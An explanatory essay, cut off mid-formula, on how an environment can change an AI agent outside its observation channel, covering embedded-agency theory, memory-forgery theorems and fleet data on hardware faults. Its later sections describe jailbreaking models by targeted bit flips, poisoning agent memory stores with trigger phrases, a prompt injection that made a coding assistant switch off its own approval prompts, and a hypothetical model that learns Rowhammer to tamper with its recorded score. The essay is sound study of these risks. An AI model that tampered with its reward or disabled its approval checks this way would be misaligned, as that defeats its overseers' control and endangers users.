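# How an environment can alter an AI agent outside its observation channel, and what proofs and engineering can do about it

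## What does it mean for an environment to change an agent outside its observation channel?

An AI agent is a program that repeatedly takes in information about an environment and chooses actions that affect it. The environment can be a chess position, a company's file system or a building full of furniture. Theories of such agents usually describe this exchange as messages, with the agent sending actions and the environment sending back some information about what happened. But a real agent runs on a computer, which is in the same world as the things the agent acts on. Heat, a stray particle, another program or an engineer with the right password can all change what that computer stores or calculates without sending the agent a message. Agent theorists, hardware engineers and security researchers have all studied this kind of influence, mostly using different terms.

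### The standard loop, and AIXI

In the standard model, the agent and the environment take turns. At time t the agent outputs an action aₜ. The environment does some computation, which usually changes its hidden state, and returns a percept eₜ. A percept consists of an observation, such as a camera image, and a reward, a number that scores how well things are going. The record a₁e₁…aₜeₜ is the history, and a policy is a rule that takes a history and gives the next action. The observation channel is the route by which percepts reach the agent, and in this model the environment can affect the agent only through that channel.

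The software demonstration *AIXIjs* (2017) states a further assumption, that the agent can take any of its actions in every state, so nothing in the environment can disable one. These assumptions persist. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) write in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that the standard theory of model-free reinforcement learning (learning from rewards without an explicit model of the environment) still treats agents as decoupled from their surroundings.

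The purest case is AIXI, an idealised agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI starts with every computable environment as a candidate. Each candidate is a program q that reads the agent's actions and prints percepts, and shorter programs count for more. If ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits and U is a universal computer that runs it, the weight that AIXI gives to a string of percepts is

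ξ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) = the sum of 2^(−ℓ(q)) over all q for which U(q, a₁…aₜ) = e₁…eₜ.

As percepts come in, programs whose output doesn't match them drop out of the sum. AIXI then picks the action with the highest expected total reward, assuming it will keep choosing well afterwards. Nobody can run AIXI. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Hutter calls it more a theory or formal definition than an algorithm, because it is only limit-computable. This means a program can produce guesses that eventually settle on the right answer, but there is no way to confirm that they have settled.

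*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives the usual comparison of an agent to a person playing a video game. The player watches the screen and presses buttons. What he sees may change what he does next, but nothing in the game overwrites how he decides. An agent is called dualistic when it is modelled this way, as being outside its environment and exchanging only actions and percepts with it.

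AIXI cannot consider tampering, even to judge it unlikely. Every program in its sum takes actions as input and outputs percepts, and a program of that form cannot express "the environment rewrites the policy." The sum also excludes AIXI itself, because it includes only computable programs and AIXI is incomputable.

### Agents that are part of the world

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, set this player, whom they name Alexei, against a second agent, Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to improve. They list four things that are true of an embedded agent like Emmy: she has no well-defined input and output channels, she is smaller than her environment, she can reason about herself and improve herself, and she consists of the same sort of parts as everything else. (Hutter's 2012 text also describes AIXI as "embedded" in an unknown environment, but there the word means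 only that the two interact.)

A camera cable and a memory bus are both strips of metal that carry voltages. A designer has decided that signals on the cable count as observations, but that decision doesn't change how either one physically works. Anything that can disturb the memory bus can therefore change the agent in a way that the loop of actions and percepts leaves out. An unobserved channel is any such route by which the environment changes the agent without going through the observation channel.

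Theorists often combine this problem with that of a real agent's limited computing power. Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, argues for separating them. An agent with unlimited computing power could still have its source code corrupted, so corruption seems to be a separate problem and may be the easier of the two.

In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring (2012) give the environment control over the agent in stages. In their intermediate model, the agent uses its current policy to propose the next one, and the environment then returns the policy the agent will actually have. This may be the proposed policy, or the environment may have changed any part of it, including its memory and code. In their full model, the environment also carries out the agent's computation. Their practical concern is that an agent may drift into very risky behaviour if it does not recognise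 that something outside it may alter its memory or its computer.

Their model is so general that the environment can write anything anywhere in the agent. This makes a separate protocol for observations redundant, so they drop it, and telling the agent something becomes the same event as modifying it. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that a model with so few assumptions makes a useful theory of intelligence. Their doubt seems fair for the present question, because a change can only be "outside the observation channel" if someone has specified a channel.

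### Four things that can change

Suppose somebody has. The alterations then fall into four groups according to what they hit.

The agent's stored memory is the most studied target of such changes. *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, by Orseau and Ring, treats this memory as part of the environment. It considers both accidents, such as amnesia after a car crash, and an adversary who replaces the true past with a plausible false one. A counterfeit memory is a stored history that differs from what the agent did and observed. For a software agent, the clearest example is a log file that another program has edited.

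The environment can also alter the agent's code or, in a neural network, the learned parameters that serve the same function. This need not be hostile. Orseau and Ring give the example of humans, who are part of the environment, updating the agent with new sensors or more efficient code. A flipped bit in one stored parameter is also a change of this kind. The agent still remembers its past but applies a slightly different rule to it.

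The environment can also alter a computation in progress. For example, an overheated processor can return a wrong sum halfway through a plan, even though the agent's memory and program stay intact. If the agent repeated the calculation after the chip cooled, it would get the right answer.

Finally, the environment can change the action after the agent chooses it, which is called action corruption. For example, the agent chooses to turn left, but a crossed wire in the motor controller makes it turn right, through no fault in the agent's reasoning. Wyeth represents action corruption as a function f that determines the action that really happens and may depend on past and present actions and percepts.

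He uses the same f to represent damage deeper inside the agent, since a damaged plan and a damaged command both result in the wrong action. This is convenient for proofs, but it doesn't show how long the damage lasts. A corrupted command lasts only one step, though its consequences may last longer. An edited log or altered parameter affects every decision that draws on it until something rewrites it.

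An example that Samuel Alexander, a co-author of Hutter's, suggested to Wyeth can show all four. A robot cleans up the site of a nuclear disaster, where some rooms are so radioactive that the radiation can flip bits in its electronics and make it misbehave. The flipped bit could be in the robot's map of where it has been, its control program, a half-finished calculation, or a command already on its way to the wheels. Suppose the robot also has a camera but no radiation detector. Dangerous rooms then look like any others, and none of its percepts indicate that a bit has flipped. Whether the robot can still learn to stay out of those rooms depends on how it plans.

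### Lies and false rewards do arrive

Two familiar hazards look similar but are not changes made outside the observation channel. The first is deceptive input. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or an email, and an agent built on a language model reads and follows them. The result may be as bad as if the attacker had rewritten the program, but the text came in through the observation channel and the agent's own policy turned it into an action. A dualistic agent can, in principle, represent deceptive input. AIXI's sum, for example, includes any number of programs that print misleading percepts.

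A corrupted reward still reaches the agent through its observation channel, because the reward is part of the percept. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt et al., 2017) models an agent whose reward signal may not match the true reward, and finds that traditional reinforcement learning methods fare poorly there, even under strong simplifying assumptions. For example, a household robot might discover that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. The reward it receives is then wrong, but it arrives in the usual way. If the water also got into the processor and scrambled the robot's plans, that damage would have come through an unobserved channel.

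One test for most cases is whether a bystander who knows the agent's program and stored memory, and sees every percept that arrives, could predict what the agent does next (or the exact odds, for an agent that randomises). If so, everything that mattered came through the observation channel. The bystander could predict the effect of an injected prompt, which arrives as a percept, but not the effect of a flipped bit.

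### Two meanings of "side channel"

In computer security, a side channel usually leaks information out of a system. For example, a chip may draw slightly more power or take slightly longer depending on the secret key it is processing, and an attacker who measures the difference can recover the key. Some agent theorists also use the term for routes by which the environment affects an agent. Wyeth, for instance, writes of an agent's actions being corrupted through side channels.

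Wyeth discusses a thought experiment that contains both a side channel and an unobserved channel. In the "Heating Up" game, devised by the researcher Nate Soares, an agent faces a box that is meant to give out one prize. The agent can crack the box and take all ten, but only by running a very long computation, and the box has a thermometer and destroys the prizes if the agent gives off too much heat. The heat is a side channel in the security sense because it leaks information about what goes on inside the agent. Wyeth thinks the example is weak, because an approximation of AIXI that controls its own computations would learn that long ones lead the box to destroy the prizes. He proposes a harsher version in which the heat makes the agent's own hardware fail, so that it takes decisions it did not intend. In this version the heat is an unobserved channel because it affects the agent's internal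 workings.

### Measuring what gets past the boundary

The bystander test gives a yes or a no. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, has proposed a quantity that does a similar job by degrees, as part of a wider attempt to define the boundaries of living systems. He splits the full state of the world at each moment into an interior V (he calls it the viscera), an environment E, and a boundary between them. The boundary has a passive part P, which the environment mostly controls and which plays the role of perception, and an active part A, which the interior mostly controls and which plays the role of action. Infiltration at time t is then

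I( Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁ ; Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ ).

The expression is a conditional mutual information, measured in bits. It measures how much knowing the environment's state would improve a prediction of the agent's next interior state and next action, if one already knew the agent's present interior and both parts of its boundary. It is zero if everything that reaches the interior comes through P. Exfiltration measures the reverse, the information about the interior that reaches the environment beyond what A carries. The security researcher's side channel is therefore a case of exfiltration, and the unobserved channel is a case of infiltration.

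A decision rule in Critch's sense depends only on V, A and P, so it can describe the agent exactly only if infiltration is zero. Any infiltration therefore limits how well a policy of the kind assumed in AIXI's standard loop can describe what the agent does.

A toy version of the clean-up robot shows some gaps in the measure. Suppose the robot's interior is a single bit that stays the same unless a particle strikes and flips it. A strike happens with probability p at each step, and the robot's sensors give no sign of it. Infiltration is then one full bit per step when p is one half, and about 0.011 bits when p is one in a thousand. When p is one, the bit flips at every step, yet infiltration is zero, as it is for a perfectly shielded robot, because mutual information doesn't capture an influence that never varies. The figure thus depends on which histories of the world one counts as possible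 and how likely each is, so a robot will score very well if engineers only consider histories in which it works in clean rooms. The measure also counts bits without considering how much harm the changes do. Critch also leaves open how to combine the steps, for example by taking an average or a maximum, and this choice matters a good deal if only one in a thousand of the rooms the robot crosses is hot.

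The larger gap is that someone must draw the boundary between agent and environment before infiltration can be measured. If the particle strikes are put into P because the surface of the memory chip is where the world touches the robot, infiltration drops to zero, although the same bits flip. For an artificial agent, the designer's list of inputs can reasonably define the channel, which would exclude the strikes because the control program never reads them as input. But the list doesn't always settle what belongs to the agent. Suppose an agent keeps notes on a disk and reads them back each morning. If the disk is part of the agent, a stranger who edits the notes has planted a false memory. If the disk is part of the environment, the stranger has only shown the agent a misleading document, and nothing has bypassed the observation channel.

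## By what routes are real AI systems altered?

The clean-up robot was invented, but bits also flip in ordinary data centres. Cosmic rays cause some of the flips, and worn or badly made chips sometimes calculate wrongly. An attacker can also flip bits on purpose or edit the agent's files directly. Researchers have measured how often several of these things happen, but they use different units (devices, gigabytes of memory, weeks of training), so the figures don't give a single rate at which the world alters an agent.

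### Particle strikes

Cosmic rays that hit the upper atmosphere produce neutrons, some of which reach the ground and pass through computer chips. Occasionally a neutron hits an atom in the silicon and releases enough electric charge to flip a stored bit or send a false pulse through a circuit during a calculation. Engineers call this a soft error because it does no lasting damage to the chip.

The usual figure for soft errors is one fault per million devices, which Meta (2025) gives as the level to which the industry had historically reduced such flips. The figure is probably less reliable than it looks, because *Detecting silent data corruptions in the wild* (2022), an earlier paper on Meta's machines, describes it as the rate that earlier studies assumed when they modelled faults. Meta (2025) also gives no time period, and without one the rate can't be used to predict how many faults to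 expect.

Many servers protect their memory with an error-correcting code (ECC). The memory stores a few check bits alongside each block of data, which typically lets the hardware repair one flipped bit in the block and detect two. Circuits that add and multiply are harder to protect this way, and *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) points to faults in unprotected logic as a remaining source of wrong results.

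Satellites orbit without the atmosphere's protection from radiation. In November 2025 Google announced Project Suncatcher, a plan for AI computing on solar-powered satellites, and reported testing its Trillium chip in a beam of 67 MeV protons. Google expected a shielded chip to absorb about 750 rad (a unit of radiation dose) over a five-year mission. The most sensitive part was the high-bandwidth memory beside the processor, which began to behave irregularly after about 2,000 rad. One chip took 15,000 rad, the highest dose in the test, without a permanent failure from accumulated radiation. These thresholds apply to gradual damage. A single proton can flip a bit even on the first day of a mission, so an operator can't use them to predict how many calculations will go wrong.

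### Processors that calculate wrongly

Even without radiation, a small manufacturing defect or years of wear can make a circuit give wrong results for certain instructions and data, perhaps only when the chip is hot. A wrong result that raises no error signal is called silent data corruption. At Meta, for example, one machine sometimes calculated the size of a file as zero, and a database lost files as a result.

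The most precise fleet figures come from Alibaba. *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that 3.61 in every 10,000 processors silently produced wrong results, based on tests of more than a million of the company's processors over 32 months. The paper compares this with looser figures from Google, which reported a few bad cores per several thousand machines, and Meta, which reported hundreds of bad processors in hundreds of thousands of machines. Meta now puts the rate at about one device in a thousand, roughly a thousand times its figure for soft errors. Alibaba's rate is a bit over a third of Meta's, so the estimates agree fairly well given that the companies use different chips and tests.

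Alibaba caught about nine in ten of its faulty processors before they went into service. Regular tests of machines already in service found only 0.348 faulty processors per 10,000. The tests miss some defects, and Wang and colleagues found a few only after long debugging. The rate of faulty processors varied more than a hundredfold between chip designs, and newer designs were no better.

These figures measure how many chips are defective, not how often a defective chip makes a mistake. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, studied the error rate in 23 defective graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that run most large AI models) from clusters at ByteDance, the Chinese technology company. They repeated the exact workload that had triggered the alert and counted how often the result was wrong. The worst chips were wrong every time, and the least affected about once in a hundred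 million repeats. Standard stress tests had missed more than 60% of the company's defective devices, partly because many faults show up only with particular data.

Wear seems to matter more in ByteDance's GPUs than in Alibaba's processors. Only a quarter of the faults appeared in testing before deployment, while 40% appeared about a year after it. The errors arose while the chips were calculating, not in the memory, which had ECC.

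Repeating a calculation on another core (processing unit) of the same chip would catch many of the errors caused by defective cores, but not all of them. *SiliFuzz* (2021), which describes a testing tool from Google, reports that nearly all the faults the tool found were confined to one physical core, and only a handful affected many cores. At Alibaba, only about half of the faulty processors had a single bad core, and the rest had faults on every core. Repeating the calculation on the same core is less reliable, because a defective core can give the same wrong answer again and again, whereas an overheated but healthy processor may get the right answer once it has cooled.

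### Silent errors in large training runs

A large training run uses so many chips that faults rare on any one chip occur regularly. Meta used up to 16,000 GPUs to train the largest Llama 3 language model. According to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), the company attributed six unplanned interruptions in 54 days to silent data corruption, or one every nine days. The same paper cites Google's estimate of one such event every week or two while training its Gemini models. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* reports that silent corruption accounted for 1.4% of the unexpected GPU interruptions at Meta.

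If all 16,000 chips ran throughout, Meta's figure works out to roughly one known event per 400 years of GPU time, so on average an agent on a single GPU would hardly ever encounter such a fault. But the faults are concentrated in a few chips, and an unlucky agent might run on one that gets the same operation wrong every day.

The figure also leaves out errors that nobody noticed, and there may be many. Meta describes two ways silent errors disrupt training, the first much easier to count than the second. In the first, a corrupted value becomes "not a number", a special code for an undefined result, which spreads through later calculations until the whole cluster stops. In the second, the corrupted value stays within the normal range, so the other machines accept it as correct. Training seems to continue, but the model stops improving, sometimes for weeks or months.

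Once a model is in use, one faulty machine can give wrong results to thousands of users, and Meta warns that corrupted results can bypass rules on privacy or integrity.

### Disturbing neighbouring memory cells

Most computer memory stores each bit as a small electric charge in a cell. The charge leaks, so the hardware rewrites every row of cells many times a second. In an effect called Rowhammer, a program reads one row over and over, and the electrical disturbance makes cells in nearby rows leak faster, so some of their bits flip before the next rewrite. The program never writes to the memory it changes, so the usual rules about which program may write where don't stop it.

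Researchers have known about Rowhammer in ordinary computer memory for more than a decade, but only recently showed it on separate graphics cards. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) reported eight bit flips in the four sections of memory tested on an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation card, or about 16 flips per gigabyte. Three more attacks on the same card followed, and the best reached 758 flips per gigabyte.

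*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) then reported far higher counts, with about 114,000 flips per gigabyte on the A6000 and 378,000 on the related A5000, both with ECC switched off. A well-known attack on ordinary computer memory reached 550,000. Much of the earlier reassurance about GPUs therefore came from weak attacks, and a low count may only mean that nobody has found a better attack yet.

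NVIDIA recommends ECC as the main defence against Rowhammer on its GPUs, and ECC stopped the earlier attacks. With ECC on, *GPUThor* still caused about one uncorrectable error an hour on the A6000, and each one made the card unusable until someone reset it. More seriously, three bit flips in one block can make ECC "correct" the data to another wrong value without reporting an error. The experimenters used errors that got past ECC to give an ordinary program full control of the host computer.

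The attack works only if the attacker can run a program on the victim's GPU. It failed on the newer workstation cards and on every card the team tried that had high-bandwidth memory, the type in data-centre chips such as NVIDIA's A100 and H100. *GPUHammer* had also produced no flips on an A100. High-bandwidth memory may still be vulnerable, because laboratory tests have flipped bits in an older generation of it by the same effect, and error correction built into the memory chip can hide single flips from an experimenter. For now, there is good evidence of danger to a model on a shared workstation card from the affected generation, but little evidence of danger to a model that has a data-centre chip to itself.

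### Voltage and clock manipulation

A digital circuit takes time to settle to its output, and it takes longer when the supply voltage is low. If someone lowers the voltage or speeds up the clock too far, the processor stores the value before the circuit has settled and continues with a wrong number. Many processors let software adjust both settings to save power.

*CLKSCREW* (Tang, Sethumadhavan and Stolfo, 2017) used those settings to break into the protected area of a phone's processor. *Plundervolt* (Murdock, Oswald and colleagues, 2020) attacked SGX in a similar way. SGX is an Intel feature that encrypts part of a program's memory so that even the operating system cannot tamper with it. The encryption didn't stop the attack because the fault occurred during the calculation. The attacker needed administrator rights on the machine, and Intel responded with an update that can disable the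 voltage control.

Both are demonstrations on ordinary processors, so they give no rate to compare with the fleet studies. They matter most for an agent that runs on someone else's computer, since the computer's owner usually has administrator rights.

### What one flipped bit does to a model

The effect of a flip depends heavily on which bit it hits. Many AI models store their parameters, or weights, in a 16-bit format called bfloat16. It has one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent (which sets the scale of the number) and seven for the fraction (which sets the exact value within that scale). If s is the sign bit, E the exponent bits read as a whole number and F the fraction bits read the same way, an ordinary value is

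(−1)^s × 2^(E − 127) × (1 + F/128).

A weight of 0.5 has s = 0, E = 126 and F = 0. In binary, 126 is 01111110. Flipping the top exponent bit adds 128 to E, so the weight becomes 2^127, or about 1.7 × 10^38. Flipping the lowest fraction bit changes F from 0 to 1, and the weight becomes 0.504.

| Bit that flips in 0.5 | New value |
|---|---|
| Sign | −0.5 |
| Top exponent bit | about 1.7 × 10^38 |
| Second exponent bit | about 2.7 × 10^−20 |
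| Lowest exponent bit | 1.0 |
| Top fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Lowest fraction bit | about 0.504 |

In the worst case, a single bit flip makes a weight vastly larger, or turns it into infinity or "not a number". This can happen to nearly every weight in a typical model, because any number smaller than 2 in size has a zero in its top exponent bit, and flipping that bit always has this effect. If a flip is equally likely to hit any of a weight's sixteen bits, about one flip in sixteen does this.

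*GPUHammer* measured both extremes in image classifiers, using a different 16-bit format in which flipping the top exponent bit multiplies a small weight by 65,536. One such flip cut ResNet50's accuracy from 80% to less than 0.1%. Flips in fraction bits lowered the five tested models' accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. These results are for the most harmful of 50 positions tried for each flip, so the near-total collapse is a worst case. But within eight tries with one of the exponent flips, the models had on average lost over 99% of their accuracy.

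Defective processors seem to produce more of the mild errors. Wang and colleagues found that wrong floating-point results at Alibaba tended to have bit flips in the fraction. This limits the damage from each error but makes it harder to catch, because a check for implausible numbers will let 0.504 through.

How much damage a language model can survive also depends on which weights are damaged. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set individual weights to zero in Llama-7B, which has about seven billion weights. Removing one particular weight destroyed the model's ability to produce sensible text, while removing thousands of other unusually large weights lowered its scores by only a few percentage points. They deleted weights rather than flipping bits, but the result carries over because, as the table shows, a flip in the second exponent bit can shrink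 a weight effectively to zero.

An attacker who can choose which bits to flip can change a model's behavior without wrecking its output. Coalson, Woo and colleagues (2025), in *PrisonBreak*, jailbroke language models with at most 25 targeted flips, making them answer requests that their developers had trained them to refuse. In some ways this is worse than a collapse into nonsense, which is easier to spot.

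Errors during training are less predictable. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) describes faults that researchers injected while training models of 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters. The effect varied with the position of the affected bit, the function that was running and the stage of execution. Zheng and colleagues describe a case on a ByteDance cluster, where engineers started ten training runs from the same saved copy of a model. In six of them the loss, which measures the model's error, suddenly jumped at points that differed between runs. A software bug would probably have struck at the same point each time, so the engineers suspected the hardware. They stopped the training and took the affected machines offline to confirm that a GPU was defective.

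### Programs that rewrite the agent's files

An attacker who can edit the agent's files doesn't need these physical methods. An agent built on a language model usually keeps much of itself in ordinary files, which may include notes from earlier sessions, settings for what it can do without asking, and descriptions of its tools. On a typical personal computer, any program running under the same user account can change these files.

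Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentPoison*, planted false entries in the stores of past cases or documents that three language-model agents consulted. One agent drove a simulated car, one answered questions and one handled health records. The false entries made up less than 0.1% of each store, yet the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time on average when a trigger phrase was present, and it barely changed the agents' normal performance. That success rate applies only once someone has tampered with the store, and I know of no survey of how often that happens in practice.

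Like the notes on a disk, these entries are fake memories if the store belongs to the agent and deceptive input if it doesn't. The damage is the same, but the defences differ because an agent has more reason to question a document than its own record of what it did.

A message that arrives through the observation channel can also lastingly change the agent's files. In August 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported that hidden instructions could make GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, edit its own settings so that it stopped asking the user before it ran commands. Microsoft has since fixed the flaw. The instructions were an ordinary prompt injection, but the altered settings would have applied to whatever the agent did next, even if it never read the instructions again.

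Hardware attacks can make this kind of rewriting possible. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) used Rowhammer on a card without ECC to let one program read and change another's GPU memory. They altered a single branch, a point where a program chooses between two paths, in a mathematical library used by the victim's models. Accuracy fell from as much as 80% to zero. The weights were unchanged, so checking them alone would not have revealed the attack. The same access let the researchers copy a language model's weights, which leaks information but does not change the agent.

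### When the agent's own program disturbs the hardware

The disturbance can also start with the agent's own program. In *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, Abram Demski lists dangerous hardware manipulation among the ways a trained model could go wrong. One of his examples is a model that develops a Rowhammer attack during training because the attack raises its recorded score. Training favours whatever scores well, so it will also favour flipping bits in the stored score if the result looks the same as better work.

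Demski borrows his terms from Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of agents. A Cartesian daemon is an unwanted goal-seeking program that arises inside a trained system but keeps to the system's intended inputs and outputs. A non-Cartesian daemon acts outside them, for example on the hardware. The name refers to Descartes, who separated mind from matter much as a dualistic model separates an agent from its environment. Kosoy makes a related criticism of AIXI in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), arguing that such agents treat their own position in the universe as privileged.

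Testing a model's outputs can't rule out a non-Cartesian daemon, because the outputs could all be correct while the calculation that produces them disturbs adjacent memory.

The GPU experiments make the physical part of this scenario credible, since they needed only an ordinary program with no special privileges. They don't show that training would ever produce such a program. The researchers had to work out the memory's layout and time their accesses carefully, whereas a neural network's weights have little influence over the order in which the chip reads its memory. The scenario is more plausible for an agent that writes and runs its own code, because it has far more control over how memory is accessed.

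Heavy computation alone can have a milder effect of the same kind. *LLM-PRISM* notes that heavy training workloads can bring out hidden defects that factory tests would probably miss. Zheng and colleagues report that the vendor attributed the late faults at ByteDance to electrical stress from repeated intensive calculation, which gradually changes the circuits' resistance. This resembles the harsher version of Wyeth's "Heating Up" game, in which an agent's long calculations make its own hardware fail. In the real case, the damage can take a year to appear, and by then the agent would find it very hard to connect a wrong answer with the work that caused it.

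## Can an agent tell that its memory has been altered?

If someone edits the clean-up robot's log overnight, the robot can check the log only against its own program, so any sign of tampering has to be in the log itself. In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, Orseau and Ring ask whether an agent with unlimited computing power could find such signs. The answer depends on whether the agent has anything else it can trust, such as a clock, and on how well the forger can predict what the agent would have done.

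In Orseau and Ring's model, the environment controls the agent's whole memory but not its code. At each step the agent reads its memory and chooses an action, and the environment then returns the agent's complete memory for the next step. An honest environment returns the old memory plus one new pair, the latest action and an observation, but a dishonest one can return anything. In symbols, the first memory m₁ is empty and mₜ₊₁ = oₜ, where oₜ is the environment's output at step t. They first assume that the agent plans as if its memory were its real history.

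### True, counterfeit and consistent histories

A history is true if it has the right length and nobody has revised it. More exactly, the memory at step t must contain t − 1 pairs, and each memory must begin with an exact copy of the one before. Any other history is counterfeit. (Taken literally, this definition also accepts a log that recorded the wrong action from the start. The proofs need the further condition that each new pair contains the action the agent really took.)

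A history can be true in this sense even if its observations are inaccurate. If the environment reports that a hot room is cool, the false report is only deceptive input. The history becomes counterfeit if the environment later changes the entry that records this report.

The agent can't check either condition directly, because it has no copies of its old memories and doesn't know the step number. But it can check a weaker condition, that its history is policy-consistent, meaning that every stored action is the one its policy would have chosen given the observations stored before it. A deterministic agent always acts the same way given the same memory, so it can check this by rerunning its policy on each stretch of the log.

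Theorem 1 states that an agent can prove that some histories are counterfeit. In a true history, the agent chose each stored action by applying its policy to the pairs stored before it, and nobody has changed those pairs since. Rerunning the policy must therefore reproduce every stored action, and if any action differs, the history is counterfeit. For example, if the robot always leaves a room when a red light comes on, an entry in which it saw the light and stayed must be forged.

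A mismatch proves forgery, but a forged history can still pass the check, because the check exposes a changed observation only if the change would have led to a different action. If the robot's policy ignores the colour of the walls, a forger can change every wall colour in the log without being detected. Orseau and Ring point out that the check also fails if the environment can change the agent's code, because an odd action may then have come from an earlier version of the agent. Researchers have started to test whether trained systems can recognise their own past actions. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes tests in which eight language models were asked whether someone had inserted text into their earlier turns.

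### Cutting the history back

Even a long record of complicated behaviour can be forged. Theorem 2 shows that the number of alterations can grow in proportion to the number of steps while the history stays policy-consistent.

The proof gives a recipe for the environment. It adds pairs honestly for a while, then cuts off the most recent ones and changes the last observation that remains. With cycles of four steps, the first eight steps go like this:

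| Real step | What the environment does to the memory | Pairs stored afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adds a pair | 1 |
| 2 | Adds a pair | 2 |
| 3 | Adds a pair | 3 |
| 4 | Cuts back to the second pair and changes its observation | 2 |
| 5 | Adds a pair | 3 |
| 6 | Adds a pair | 4 |
| 7 | Adds a pair | 5 |
| 8 | Cuts back to the fourth pair and changes its observation | 4 |

Each cycle leaves two more pairs in the memory and includes one alteration. After 40 real steps, the agent's memory contains 20 steps, and the environment has altered it 10 times.

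This memory passes the policy check. The environment changes each observation while it is still the last one in the memory, so no stored action depends on it yet. The agent then bases its next action on the changed entry, which keeps the record consistent. The environment doesn't need to predict anything, so the method works against every deterministic agent, however intelligent.

The environment also learns more about the agent than the agent can detect. It has seen 40 actions, including the agent's responses to two different observations at the same point in its history, but the agent has a record of only 20. An interviewer could do the same to a person by asking a question, wiping the person's memory and asking again in different words. Something similar could happen to real AI agents. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues,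 2023) mentions that a tester might run an agent in a simulation to see whether it can be trusted, and that the copy working in the real world would generally not know what happened in the simulation.

### What a trustworthy clock adds

A clock that the environment can't change would expose this method by showing 40 steps when the memory held only 20. Orseau and Ring call a history watch-consistent if it contains as many pairs as there have been real interactions. To avoid being detected by the clock, a forger has to supply a history of the right length at every step. The forger must work out what the agent would have done in a past that never happened, because the forger can no longer return the agent to an earlier point and see what it does.

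Whether a forger can do this seems to depend on the agent's goal. Orseau and Ring prove their three theorems but give only arguments for the claims about particular agents with clocks.

A prediction-seeking agent tries to make its next observation match its best guess. In an environment that always shows it zeros, or one that always shows it ones, the agent makes a limited number of wrong predictions, after which an ordinary program can compute its behaviour. Let T be a step by which this has happened in both environments. A forging environment can show the agent zeros for T steps, then replace its entire history at every step, alternating between all ones and all zeros. Each forged history has the right length and contains the actions the agent would have taken if that history were real. To produce these actions, the forging environment's program stores a table of the agent's first T actions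 in each of the two original environments and computes the rest. Nobody has to know T or the table, because the claim is only that such an environment exists.

The same argument applies to reward-seeking agents such as AIXI, since in some environments they stop exploring and settle into a computable routine. A better exploration strategy may not protect them, because they would still have to spend a growing share of their time using what they already know. Orseau and Ring think the argument holds if a forger can predict when the agents will do so.

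The knowledge-seeking agent, which chooses actions that rule out as many candidate environments as possible, may do better. Orseau and Ring argue that, if it has a trustworthy clock, no environment can fool it more than finitely many times. If a program could keep predicting the agent's actions, someone could design a second environment that differs from the true one only in how it responds to actions the agent will never take, and the agent would never discover the difference. But Orseau proved in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* that a knowledge-seeking agent eventually explores its world optimally, which should lead it to tell the two environments apart. So no program can keep predicting the agent, and someone forging its memory can't fill in its past actions.

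Orseau and Ring point out a gap in this argument. A forger might be able to turn the real history into a false one without predicting anything, for example by swapping all the 0s and 1s. That swap fails because the agent's first action is always the same, but they don't rule out subtler ones.

The argument also covers only environments without randomness. According to *AIXIjs*, the knowledge-seeking agents that Orseau proposed in 2011 fail in general in environments with randomness. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) explains that one of them seeks out noise instead of trying to tell environments apart. Orseau et al. later designed a version that doesn't mistake noise for information (*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*), but the argument about forgery would have to be redone for that agent.

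A larger limit is that the argument needs an agent that no program can predict. These ideal agents are all incomputable, but a deterministic agent on a real computer is itself a program. A forger with a copy of it can run the copy on invented observations, record its actions and produce a history that passes both checks.

### When random choices do better

An agent can be unpredictable by choosing at random. Theorem 3 shows that in some environments even the crudest random agent does better than every deterministic one. The memory can now take any form, not just a log.

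In a slightly simplified version of the proof, the environment gives no reward for the first two steps and returns the same memory, o₀, whatever the agent does. It records the agent's second action, a₂, and picks one different action as the winner. From the third step on, it gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent plays the winner. Otherwise it gives no reward and returns o₀ again.

A deterministic agent plays a₂ at the second step because its policy prescribes a₂ for o₀. At the third step its memory is o₀ again, so it plays a₂ again and earns nothing. This repeats forever, so its average reward is zero. An agent that ignores its memory and chooses uniformly at random from the |A| available actions plays the winning action with probability 1/|A| at each step. Its average reward tends to 1/|A|, which is 0.2 with five actions.

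The published proof also gives 1/|A|, and *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) repeats the figure. But the environment in that proof rewards every action except a₂, so the random agent would earn 1 − 1/|A|, or 0.8 with five actions. The figures are equal only when there are two actions. The theorem holds with either figure, since the deterministic agent still earns nothing.

The deterministic agent loses because the environment remembers a₂ and the agent doesn't. With an intact log it could see that a₂ had failed and try something else. Tewolde and colleagues make the general point that an agent planning alone with perfect recall never strictly needs to randomise, whereas a forgetful agent may have to. One of their examples is the absent-minded driver, who passes two identical exits and can't remember whether he has already passed one. In the usual version, the first exit is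 worth 0, the second is worth 4, and missing both is worth 1. Always exiting earns him 0 and always driving on earns him 1. If he drives on with probability p at each exit, he can expect

4p(1 − p) + p²,

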